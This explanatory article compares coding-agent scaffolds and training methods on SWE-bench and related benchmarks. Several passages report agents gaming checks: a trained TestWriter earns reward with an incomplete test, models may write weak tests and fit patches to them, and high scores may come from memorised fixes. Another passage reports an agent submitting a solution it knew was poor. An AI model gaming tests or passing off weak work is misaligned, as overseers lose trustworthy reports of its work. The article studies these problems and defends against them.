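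Designers could add a step to a fixed pipeline to send failed tests back to the model for another try. This would help with bugs that need one correction, and the order of steps would still be fixed. It would help less when a failed test means the model has to search a different part of the code, because the designers would have to predict that need and add a step for it.

Some failures come from assumptions about what a project looks like. For some TypeScript projects, such as the interface library Material UI, the list of files was too long for the model's prompt, so Agentless failed at its first step. In some JavaScript projects, the program that picks out functions couldn't recognize arrow functions, a common shorthand for writing functions, so Agentless couldn't build the excerpts it needed. A person could fix both faults, but an agent with a command line could get around them during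 the run by listing one folder at a time or opening the file directly.

Agents also have fixed rules that can fail. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, many runs reached the limit of 50 rounds, some without submitting anything. In other cases, the model wrote a sensible sequence of commands in one turn, but a human-written rule made the scaffold run only the last one, which submitted the work too early.

Setting up a project so that its tests can run is probably the clearest case for letting the model choose its own steps. Each project needs its own software, and the error from one failed installation often determines what to try next. People did this work by hand for earlier benchmarks, and spent over 200 hours on it for the SWE-Gym dataset. Zhang and colleagues built an agent-based tool, RepoLaunch, to do it for SWE-bench-Live.

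RepoLaunch runs agents inside a fixed sequence of steps. It first finds the files that explain how to install the project and picks a basic system to install it on. An agent then types commands and reads the results until it predicts that the tests will pass or it reaches a step limit. A second agent runs the tests and sends any failures back to the first. If the tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the set-up.

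```
files = find the installation instructions
base  = model("Which basic system fits?", files)
repeat:
    setup agent works until it is satisfied or reaches its limit
    failures = verifying agent runs the tests
    if no failures: save the set-up and stop
    give the failures to the setup agent
```

The researchers also solved one recurring problem for the agent. Installation programs normally fetch the newest version of every package, which can break an older project, so the researchers made the program offer only versions that existed when the issue's code was current. They could build this rule in advance because the same problem affected many projects. The installation commands differed between projects, so they left those to the agent.

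## What happens when models are trained on the pipeline's steps?

A model trained on the separate steps of a fixed pipeline can use much of that training when it later works as an agent. The clearest evidence comes from Kimi-Dev, an open model that Moonshot AI trained mainly to pick files, write patches and write tests. It then needed about a fiftieth as many agent examples as its starting model to reach the same score. But experiments from 2026 suggest that this advantage disappears when a model has plenty of good agent runs to learn from.

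### Why single steps are easier to reward

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning. The model tries a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A pipeline suits this method because each step is one prompt and one answer, which a program can check immediately. For the comma bug, the program can compare the files the model names with the files the developer changed, run tests on a patch, and check that a new test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code.

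An agent usually gets its reward only at the end of a run, after dozens of turns. A common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then spreads that one reward over everything the model wrote:

```
credit for every word of one try
    = (reward for this try - average reward of all tries)
      / standard deviation of the rewards
```

Suppose an agent finds `export.py` on turn 5, fixes the bug on turn 20 and breaks the fix on turn 50. The run fails, so training makes the good early choices less likely along with the bad late one. Other runs can correct this, but it may take many. If every attempt at a task fails, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

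*SWE-RM* (2025) points out that rewards based on tests can't distinguish two runs with the same outcome, even if one reached it through careful work and the other by luck. It proposes using a second model that gives finer scores without running tests. Yang and colleagues, who built Kimi-Dev, add that reinforcement learning often becomes unstable when runs last more than a few dozen steps. A model with no preparation may also misuse its tools or repeat the same actions endlessly.

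### SWE-RL: a reward for resembling the real fix

In early 2025, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on just one pipeline step (*SWE-RL*, 2025). They gave it an issue and the full text of some relevant files, and had it reason about the bug and write a Search/Replace edit. One of the researchers, Lingming Zhang, had also worked on Agentless.

Running tests would have required a working set-up for every project, so they compared the text of each patch with the developer's:

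```
reward = -1                                  if the edit has the wrong format
reward = text similarity to the real patch   otherwise, from 0 to 1
```

The training data drew on about 11 million pull requests, none from the projects in SWE-bench. The prompts also included files that didn't need changes, because in earlier experiments without such files, the model had learned to edit every file it saw.

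The reward can score a correct patch below a broken one. If the developer fixed the comma bug by adding quotation marks by hand, a correct patch that used Python's built-in spreadsheet tools would score badly, while a near copy of the developer's patch with one fatal mistake would score well. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage valid alternatives. But partial credit was useful despite being inaccurate. When they tried a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, the average reward stayed close to zero throughout training and the model improved less.

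The trained model resolved 41.0% of Verified in Agentless Mini, a simplified version of the pipeline, with 500 patches and 30 tests per issue. With 20 patches, it resolved 33.6%. The researchers also measured the repair step alone, giving the model the right files and one try:

| Version of Llama 3.3 | Edits in the right format | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After learning from written examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
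| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from writing edits that the program could read. Among correctly formatted edits, the untrained model had a higher success rate, about 44% compared with 36% after reinforcement learning, but it may have managed the format mainly on easier tasks. The five-point gap between the two trained versions could be due to chance.

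Wei and colleagues also thought the pipeline's "external structure" prevented the model from learning from feedback and from considering the whole problem at once, so they planned to train agents next.

### How Kimi-Dev learned two roles

In September 2025, Yang and colleagues replaced text similarity with test results. They divided the pipeline into two roles, a BugFixer that writes patches and a TestWriter that writes tests to reproduce the bug. One model plays both roles, and in each it chooses the files and then edits them. The TestWriter adds its tests to the project's own test files, whereas Agentless writes a separate script.

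The researchers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They first mid-trained it, which means they continued this text prediction on more specialized material. The mix came to about 150 billion tokens, counting repeats, because they used some of the material four times.

| Material | Tokens | Tokens after repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests rewritten as pipeline prompts and answers | 50 billion | 50 billion |
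| Developers' changes in order, with their messages | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Model-written reasoning about which files to change | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Simulated agent runs | 10 billion | 40 billion |

The simulated agent could search and open files but couldn't run any code. The researchers sometimes had it open a wrong file and then added a remark that the file needed no change, to teach the model to correct itself. They built the editing part of each run from a developer's real changes and used the developer's messages as the agent's reasoning.

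In the second stage, the model learned from worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, which taught it to reason at length in both roles. The third stage used reinforcement learning on the editing step only, because the model was already good at finding files. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the developer's tests, and a test received 1 if it failed on the old code and passed with the developer's fix. Otherwise, the reward was 0.

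The researchers set aside tasks that the model failed in all 16 of its first tries, since these gave no training signal. They brought some back as the model improved.

Rewards based on tests can still be wrong. On one Django task, the TestWriter earned its reward with a test that checked only one of the two places it should have, so an incorrect patch that handled only that place could pass.

### Scoring 40 patches against 40 tests

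After training, the model writes 40 patches and 40 sets of tests for each issue. The program drops any set that doesn't fail on the old code, then runs every patch against all the others. Each patch *i* gets a score:

```
S(i) = sum of FP(i,j) / sum of F(j)  +  sum of PP(i,j) / sum of P(j)

F(j)     tests in set j that fail on the old code
FP(i,j)  how many of those pass after patch i
P(j)     tests in set j that pass on the old code
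PP(i,j)  how many of those still pass after patch i
```

Each sum runs over all the remaining sets *j*. The first fraction measures how much of the reported problem the patch fixes, and the second measures how much working behaviour it preserves. Suppose the sets for the comma bug contain four tests that fail on the old code and ten that pass:

| Patch | Failing tests fixed | Passing tests kept | Score |
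|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks inside `join_fields` | 4 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 1.9 |
| Turn commas into semicolons | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Add quotation marks in `export.py` | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 2.0 |

The third patch wins no matter how few copies of it the model wrote. As in Agentless, a faulty test that no patch can pass does little harm. But the program runs only the test files that the TestWriter edited, so the first and third patches would tie if the TestWriter never edited the file containing the log test.

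This selection raised Kimi-Dev's score from 48.0% with a single patch and test to 60.4%. It already beat a simple vote among 40 patches when given only three patches and three tests. It still missed some correct patches, since at least one of 30 patches was correct for 73.8% of tasks.

### From pipeline to agent

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the trained model could work without the fixed order. They fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 agent runs from SWE-smith, a public dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced these runs by working on artificial tasks in SWE-agent. They ran the fine-tuned model in SWE-agent too, with up to 100 turns per task.

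The agent resolved 48.6% of Verified in a single attempt, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's simple agent and as Kimi-Dev in the pipeline with one patch and one test. Over ten attempts, it solved 74.0% of tasks at least once, slightly more than the pipeline solved with 30 patches. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent design has more potential. However, an agent run can involve up to 100 calls to the model, so ten runs may well use more compute than 30 patches. The agent had also received extra training.

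To find out what the pipeline training contributed, the researchers trained four versions of the model on the same agent runs: the original Qwen model and the versions after each of the three training stages. They also varied the number of runs, from none to all 5,016.

The original model reached its best single-attempt score after training on all 5,016 agent runs, or about 400 million tokens. The fully trained Kimi-Dev reached that score with 100 runs, or about 8 million tokens. With no agent runs, though, Kimi-Dev did worse than the version from before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had adapted too closely to the pipeline's format.

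Kimi-Dev also benefited more from long runs than its earlier versions did. As the limit on turns rose, the original model's results levelled off after about 50 turns, the mid-trained version's after 60 and the next version's after 70. Kimi-Dev kept solving more tasks beyond 70 turns, although its reinforcement learning had used only single-turn tasks.

### Better first fixes, and somewhat better revision

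A higher agent score could come from writing better patches or from correcting bad ones. Yang and colleagues had another model label each turn of the agents' runs to find the point when an agent had finished its first fix but hadn't yet tested it. They counted how many runs would have succeeded at that point, and how many more had succeeded by the end. Each version had 1,500 runs, three on each of 500 tasks.

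| Starting point for the agent | Correct at first fix | Gained by the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| Kimi-Dev | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Of Kimi-Dev's 140 extra successes, 121 had already appeared by the first fix, so training on the pipeline's steps seems to have helped mainly with finding the code and writing the patch. Revision also improved, as the original model's agent corrected about 9% of the runs that were still wrong after the first fix, while Kimi-Dev's corrected nearly 13%, even though its remaining failures were probably harder. The count is rough because the later turns also include writing tests.

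One bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows how revision can matter. A user noticed that `Symbol` objects had gained an attribute they shouldn't have, and guessed that one of `Symbol`'s parent classes had stopped declaring a setting called `__slots__`. In the pipeline, Kimi-Dev chose the wrong file in all 40 tries, usually the obvious one, `symbol.py`. When run as agents, all four versions wrote a short script to reproduce the bug, but each one's first fix failed.

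Each agent reran the script and saw that the bug was still there. The three earlier versions then moved between several wrong files. Kimi-Dev wrote a small program that listed every class that `Symbol` inherits from and checked each for the setting. It found that the `Printable` class lacked it, and added one line to fix the bug. The researchers chose to present this single case, but the pipeline had no step for following up a failed fix this way.

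### Did practising the pipeline's steps make the difference?

Kimi-Dev's training in finding and fixing bugs mostly followed an order set by people, and the model could later use those skills without a program enforcing that order. It's less clear that the training worked because of the pipeline's steps.

First, the model could have learned the order of an agent's steps from other sources. The runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed when to search, edit, test and stop. The agent's prompt also suggested five stages: read the relevant code, reproduce the error, fix it, rerun the test and consider unusual cases. All four versions got the same runs and instructions, so these can't explain why Kimi-Dev did better than the original model, but they may explain much of how it learned to order the steps.

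Second, the mid-training wasn't purely "agentless", because simulated agent runs made up 40 billion of its roughly 150 billion tokens, and the developers' ordered changes also resembled an agent's work. Some of the apparent transfer from the pipeline could therefore come from practice at working as an agent.

Third, mid-training seems to account for most of the gain. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which presents a rival training method, estimates from a chart in the Kimi-Dev paper that the mid-trained version scored about 46.0% after fine-tuning on all the SWE-smith runs. In *daVinci-Dev*'s own test, the original Qwen model scored 38.0% after fine-tuning on the same runs. If the estimate is right, the later stages, including reinforcement learning on single steps, added only the last 2.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

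*daVinci-Dev* argues against training localization and editing separately, because an agent has to base its edits on what it has just found. Each of its training documents therefore combines an issue, the relevant files and the developer's changes. Mid-training on 68.6 billion tokens of these documents, with no simulated agent runs, led to a score of 46.4% after the same kind of fine-tuning. That matches the estimate for Kimi-Dev's mid-training, with less than half the text. Both mixes contained millions of real code changes, which may matter more than whether the training separated the steps.

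### Attempts to repeat the result in 2026

The strongest challenge to the transfer result came from *daVinci-Dev*, which used better agent runs. It collected about 18,500 successful runs by GLM-4.6, a newer model, on tasks from real repositories, and fine-tuned each starting model on them. The scores below are for single attempts on Verified in SWE-agent.

| Agent runs used for fine-tuning | Original Qwen model | Kimi-Dev | Mid-trained on whole pull requests |
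|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.0% | 48.6% | 46.4% |
| GLM-4.6, real repositories | 56.6% | 56.2% | 58.2% |

Kimi-Dev led the original model by more than ten points when both were trained on the SWE-smith runs, but the lead vanished with the better runs. Pipeline practice seems to have substituted for good agent examples, and it added little once the model had enough of them. The rival method's advantage also shrank, from 8.4 points to 1.6. This comparison had to use the finished Kimi-Dev because the mid-trained version wasn't public, and the finished model's reinforcement learning on the pipeline may have made it harder to adapt.

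Kimi-Dev's advantage had already looked fragile in its developers' tests. On SWE-bench-Live and on a benchmark covering nine programming languages, pipeline training helped most when the model was trained on few agent runs. With more runs, the original model's performance came closer to Kimi-Dev's.

NVIDIA's researchers found a smaller effect in the same direction as Kimi-Dev's. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), they had aimed reinforcement learning mainly at the repair step, which they considered the hardest part of the pipeline. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports what such training did for a smaller model that also worked as an agent:

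| Change in training | Agent's score on Verified, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add pipeline examples to the fine-tuning | 48.9% | 49.9% |
| Add reinforcement learning on pipeline repair | 49.8% | 50.8% |

The model ran in OpenHands, and the researchers conclude that better code repair carries over between scaffolds. The results are consistent with that, but each gain is only about five tasks, which could easily be luck. The reward was also less reliable than Kimi-Dev's, because most training tasks had no working test set-up and another model judged the patches instead.

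Whole-task rewards have meanwhile become more practical. *SWE-Universe* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on agent runs of up to 200 turns, with a reward that depended only on whether the final patch passed. The model's score on the nine-language benchmark rose from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%. The researchers first removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, which reduces the problem of groups in which every try gets the same reward. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* combines the two approaches by training its model first on single repairs and then on whole tasks in OpenHands, with up to 200 turns per try and 64 tries per task.

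Newer recipes prepare models for agent work without relying on a pipeline's steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training on mostly natural material, such as whole repositories, pull requests and build logs, with a limited share of agent runs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that a similar stage had little effect on an NVIDIA model's scores in OpenHands but made the model more reliable across scaffolds. Training on a pipeline's steps might have a similar benefit, but the comparison with GLM-4.6's runs couldn't have detected it, because the models were trained on runs in SWE-agent and also tested in SWE-agent.

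## How little scaffolding do coding agents now need?

With a strong model, about 100 lines of agent code and a command line are now enough to resolve most of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Commercial tools such as Claude Code and Codex contain far more code, but they haven't clearly beaten simple agents in tests that used the same model. People still write part of the plan, though. A simple agent's prompt can suggest what order to work in, and some scaffolds with more human-designed structure still raise scores.

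### An agent in about 100 lines

In July 2025, the team behind SWE-bench and SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, a much smaller version of the 2024 SWE-agent. It drops the original's special commands and gives the model only bash, the standard Linux command line, so the model searches and edits files with the same commands a programmer would use. The team says models have become capable enough that much of its earlier work on tools is unnecessary.

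The program runs a plain agent loop in which the model replies on each turn with some reasoning and one command. If the reply doesn't contain exactly one command, or if the command takes too long, the program adds an error message and continues. The run ends when the model prints an agreed phrase or reaches a limit on cost or steps.

For the comma bug, the model's commands might be:

```
grep -rn "join_fields" shop/            # find every use of the helper
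cat shop/reports/export.py              # read the export code
sed -i 's/old line/new line/' shop/reports/export.py
python -m pytest tests/                 # run the project's tests
```

The program doesn't require these commands or this order. It also never shortens or rearranges the history, so the record of a run shows researchers exactly what the model received.

The figure of 100 lines covers only the code that runs the loop. The first version needed about 100 more to connect the loop to a model and a computer, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. The 100-line figure is more relevant to planning, because the loop is where a pipeline would specify the next step, and here the model chooses it instead. The team now recommends the small agent over the original SWE-agent for most purposes.

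Live-SWE-agent, the newer project from the group behind Agentless, builds on this small agent. Its prompt encourages the model to write its own tools, as short scripts, while it works on an issue. For the comma bug, the model might write a script that lists every function that calls `join_fields`. In 2024, people had to guess in advance which tools would help, but here the model decides which ones are worth making.

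### What changes when only the model changes

The SWE-bench team's Bash Only leaderboard compares models on the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with the same configuration. The team makes small corrections but doesn't tune the configuration to raise scores. It warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent may not be comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while in version 2 the model issues them through tool calls.

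The agent resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified at its release. A month later, SWE-bench (2025) reported that the agent did about as well with GPT-5 as with Claude Sonnet 4, and that anyone could repeat the run with the smaller GPT-5-mini for $18. With Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, it resolved more than 74%.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran more than 80 models in the same agent on SWE-bench Verified. Successive models in three families scored as follows:

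| Family | Resolve rate in mini-SWE-agent, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 76.4%; 4.6: 78.2%; 4.7: 82.0%; 4.8: 88.6%; 5: 97.0% |
| GPT | 5: 69.0%; 5.2: 75.8%; 5.4: 78.2%; 5.5: 82.6%; 5.6 Sol: 96.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5: 54.4%; 3: 76.4%; 3.1: 78.8% |

Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro added 22 points. That is more than the gap of almost 16 points between GPT-4o's scores in SWE-agent and Agentless, which made the choice of scaffold look so important in 2024.

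The newer models improved most on the hardest tasks. Of the 42 Verified tasks that developers expected to take between one and four hours, GPT-5 resolved 26%, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 40%, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 90%. These results are hard to reconcile with the Agentless designers' doubt that a model could manage a long repair by itself.

But the highest scores probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI's audit found about 82 Verified tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks overall, so it must have passed at least 67 of these. A model could pass them by guessing well, but much more easily if it had seen the developers' fixes in training. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because their scores are too close to the maximum.

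A simple agent could still be holding some models back. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a web page that collects published results, lists scores from February 2026 for the same models in three scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |
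| MiniMax-M2.1 | 70.4% | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.4% | 74.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.1% | 70.6% | 71.3% |

The choice of scaffold made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 7.6 points higher in SWE-agent than in the small agent, more than chance would normally produce on 500 tasks. The other gaps could all be due to chance. So specialized tools still seem to help some models, but far less consistently than they helped GPT-4 Turbo.

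Getting a simple loop to work well also takes some care. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on SWE-bench Verified with a simple loop of its own. In February 2026 it upgraded the scaffold, the task environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch made these changes together, so the scaffold's share of the improvement is unknown. Epoch also instructs the model in its prompt not to modify the tests, since a sensible change, such as renaming a function, could make the hidden tests fail. These human decisions affect the score, but none of them fixes the order of the model's steps.

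### A plan that the model may ignore

mini-SWE-agent's loop doesn't enforce an order of work, but its prompt recommends one. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, printed the full prompt that the agent used on his own computer. Under the heading "Recommended Workflow", it lists six steps. They correspond closely to the phases of Agentless:

| Step recommended to the model | Closest step in Agentless |
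|---|---|
| Find and read the relevant files | The program narrows the code from files to functions to lines |
| Write a script that reproduces the issue | The model writes 40 candidate tests, and the program keeps one |
| Edit the code | The model writes 40 patches |
| Run the script again to check the fix | The program runs the tests on every patch |
| Test edge cases | None |
| Submit | The program submits the patch with the most votes |

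People wrote both plans, and a programmer would recognize either as the ordinary way to fix a bug. Of the two systems, only mini-SWE-agent lets the model depart from a plan that doesn't suit the task. Agentless can't search for more code after it has written its patches. A model in mini-SWE-agent can go back to the first step if its script fails, or skip the script and edit a file on its first turn.

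The prompt also lets the model revise its patch after seeing the test script's output, whereas Agentless uses its reproduction test only to choose among finished patches.

Agentless always runs the project's existing tests, but the six steps in the advice cover only the model's own script and edge cases. For the comma bug, a model that followed the steps exactly could add quotation marks inside `join_fields`, see its script succeed, try a few unusual names and submit a patch that breaks the log messages. A capable model might well run the existing tests anyway, but it would have planned that step itself.

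Gulati also recorded a run in which the model skipped some of the advice. He asked it to test the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a simple rule for generating numbers always ends up at 1. The model listed the files and searched them for "collatz". It found nothing, so it wrote a script that checked every starting number up to a million, ran it and submitted. It used four commands in all, and didn't write a separate script to reproduce a problem or test further edge cases. Skipping those steps was reasonable because there was no bug to reproduce, but a fixed pipeline would have written a reproduction test anyway.

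The program rejects any reply that doesn't contain exactly one command, and it starts each command in a fresh shell, so a change of folder doesn't carry over to the next turn. These rules control how the model communicates with the computer but leave it free to choose what to do.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much the recommended steps help, because every model on it gets the same prompt. As Willison points out, this means the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds or prompts. A proper test would run one model on the same tasks with the recommended order, with the steps shuffled, and with no advice. If the score stayed the same without the advice, the model must have learned a suitable routine in training or be able to work one out. If the score fell, part of the agent's success would still be due to the people who wrote the six steps.

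### When the same step works better as code

*CodeScout* (Suri, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It compares an extra step, in which a program always prepares a better description of the bug before the repair begins, with asking the agent to prepare that description itself.

CodeScout's program first maps the repository's classes, functions and imports. A model uses the map and the issue to choose up to 15 pieces of code to examine. For each piece, it notes how the code might relate to the bug and rates its relevance. The program discards the less relevant findings, and the model rewrites the issue to include steps to reproduce the bug, the expected behaviour and hints about where to look. An ordinary agent then uses this longer issue to repair the bug.

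This preparation resembles the first phase of Agentless, but it doesn't restrict the agent's later choices. If the hints point to the wrong file, the agent can still search elsewhere. On one Django bug, an agent given the original issue took 21 steps and failed, while an agent given the rewritten issue succeeded in six.

The table shows how many Verified tasks each model resolved in SWE-agent:

| Preparation | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Coder |
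|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114 | 194 | 183 |
| CodeScout's program prepares the issue | 125 | 209 | 207 |
| The same, but keeping irrelevant findings | 116 | 190 | 190 |
| The prompt asks the agent to do it during the run | 109 | 177 | 158 |

All three models did worse when the prompt asked them to prepare the issue themselves than when it didn't mention this step. For Qwen3 Coder, the difference between having a program enforce the step and asking the model to do it was 49 tasks. So a step in a plan can help when a program carries it out but do harm when the model only receives it as advice.

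The reason isn't clear. The preparation may have used too much of the agent's budget, which was only $0.75 to $1.00 per task. It would also have filled the agent's history with notes on irrelevant code, whereas CodeScout discards such notes before the repair starts. The third row of the table supports the second explanation, because most of the benefit disappeared when the program kept everything it found.

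Suri and colleagues also tested CodeScout in OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and report that it helped most when the model was a weak agent. The SWE-agent results only partly support this. DeepSeek-R1 resolved the fewest tasks without CodeScout, but resolved 11 more with it, compared with 24 more for Qwen3 Coder. R1 became much better at finding the right code, so it may have been unable to write a correct fix even after finding it. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, and a model that already explores code well might gain nothing.

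### What do commercial tools add?

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, also run a model in a loop, but they surround it with features for long projects and for people who want to follow the work. Human developers write part of each feature and leave the rest to the model:

| Feature | What people write | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Task list | The list tool and the advice to use it on long tasks | Which tasks to list, in what order, and when each is done |
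| Sub-agents, which are extra copies of the model with separate histories | The means to start them, and sometimes their roles | When to start one and what to ask of it |
| Instruction file | Usually the project's own rules, such as how to run its tests | How to apply the rules to the current task |
| Context compression, which replaces a long history with a summary | When to summarize, and instructions for the summary | What the summary contains |

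The task list contrasts most clearly with a fixed pipeline because the model writes a new one for each job, although people tell it that a list is useful. The instruction file lets a third party, the project's own developers, do some of the planning. If they write in it that the log tests should be run after any change to `join_fields`, a model that follows the instruction hasn't worked out that precaution itself.

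These features don't seem to make the models much better at working alone. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared each product with one of METR's own general-purpose scaffolds running the same model. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person.

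METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a scaffold called Triframe. Triframe is the most structured of the four. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and another group rates the proposals. The program then carries out the highest-rated action. The model therefore chooses every action by a procedure that people designed.

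METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) to judge the role of luck. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%. That leans towards Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models hadn't shown major improvements from the products either.

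Raising the token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, although its results had still been rising near the lower limit. A more serious limitation is that METR tested Codex with the general GPT-5 model instead of GPT-5-Codex, a version intended for that tool. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

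The products are also built for users who check in occasionally, but METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do further work, even though no one could reply.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and discovered only at the fourth step that its solution was poor. It then submitted that solution instead of trying another approach. The METR researcher wondered whether the model was reluctant to uncheck items it had already ticked off. This is a single example, but it shows that a model that writes its own plan won't necessarily revise it when the evidence changes.

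Vals AI ran two models on SWE-bench Verified, both in mini-SWE-agent and in commercial tools. Factory is a coding agent from a company of the same name.

| Model | Scaffold | Resolved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
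| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

The small agent scored higher in every comparison. With Claude Opus 4.8, its lead of 2.8 points could be luck, but with GPT-5.5 it led both products by more than six points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. However, Claude Code and Codex took about a quarter of the time and cost half as much or less. They may have let the model stop sooner or used a setting with less reasoning, so the table doesn't show that their extra features made the model worse. A programmer waiting for a fix might reasonably prefer to get one in two minutes, even if it fails slightly more often.

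A third comparison comes from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark from the company Datacurve. (It is unrelated to the 2025 coding model of the same name.) Datacurve wrote its tests by hand to check what a program does, so that any correct solution can pass. Vaughan (2026) reports an audit in which a language model reviewed 735 attempts. The audit found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly rejected 1.1% of solutions, compared with 23.9% for SWE-bench Pro.

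Datacurve runs all models in mini-SWE-agent, but it also tried Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI on a small set of tasks. Secondary accounts of the result conflict. Vaughan reports that the products did as well as mini-SWE-agent or better, while others report that mini-SWE-agent did better. The pilot is too small, and the accounts of it too inconsistent, to settle the question. A full run on DeepSWE would be useful, since its tests seem fairer than Verified's and its tasks are newer.

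### A scaffold that still adds a lot

The best recent evidence for human-designed structure comes from iCAT-Agent, presented in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (Chen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a weakness of simple agents, in which the same model writes both the patch and the test used to check it. The model may write a weak test and fit the patch to it, or write the patch first and then a test that the patch is bound to pass.

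iCAT-Agent gives these jobs to separate agents. A fixed program decides when each agent starts and what it may see:

```
if the issue lacks the file, the function, a way to fix the bug
        or a way to reproduce it:
    the explorer agent searches the code and writes a summary
start two agents side by side:
    the validator writes tests that fail on the old code
    the editor writes a patch
repeat until the validator accepts a patch or the budget runs out:
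    the validator tests the patch and reports the outcome
    the editor revises the patch
```

The editor receives the pass or fail result and a rough description of what went wrong, but never the tests themselves. The validator receives the patch without the editor's reasoning. If a patch keeps failing in the same way, the validator checks whether its own test is wrong. In one run, it found that its test had accidentally erased a default setting, and it corrected the test instead of rejecting the patch again.

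The patch writer in Agentless sees neither the tests nor their results, whereas the one in iCAT-Agent sees the results but not the tests. People decide how the work is divided, while each agent chooses its own actions within its role.

The table compares resolve rates for the same model in iCAT-Agent and in other scaffolds:

| Benchmark | Model | Other scaffold | iCAT-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 79.4% |
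| Verified | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 64.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% (SWE-agent) | 62.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 67.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | 61.1% (Claude Code kit) | 67.4% |

These gains are unlikely to be due to luck. With MiniMax M2.5, which gained the least, iCAT-Agent solved 37 tasks that mini-SWE-agent did not, and missed 19 that mini-SWE-agent solved. The difference of 18 is more than twice its standard error of about 7.5. On each benchmark, the weaker model gained more.

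The structure seems to help by making the agents check more than the example in the issue. One Django bug affected two similar functions. The model in mini-SWE-agent repaired only one. In iCAT-Agent, the validator tested the behaviour the two functions shared, so it rejected the partial fix, and the editor then repaired both.

Some of the gains may be smaller than they look, because the other scaffolds' scores depend on how they were run. GPT-5-mini scored 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent in this comparison, but Epoch cites 59.9% from the SWE-bench leaderboard, and Vals AI got 60.8%. Using Vals AI's score cuts iCAT-Agent's lead from 8.4 points to 3.8. For MiniMax M2.5, Vals AI's score is slightly lower than the one in the table, so using it doesn't shrink the gain.

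The SWE-bench Pro results need more caution. Chen and colleagues apparently took the scores for SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent from the public leaderboard, where the settings and spending limits may have been different. Those differences could account for some of the 18.5-point gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the Claude Code comparison themselves, but with a system they built from Anthropic's software kit, in which one agent directs an explorer, an editor and a validator, rather than with the ordinary product. Their result therefore shows that one multi-agent design beat another with the same model, at $1.49 per task against $2.67.

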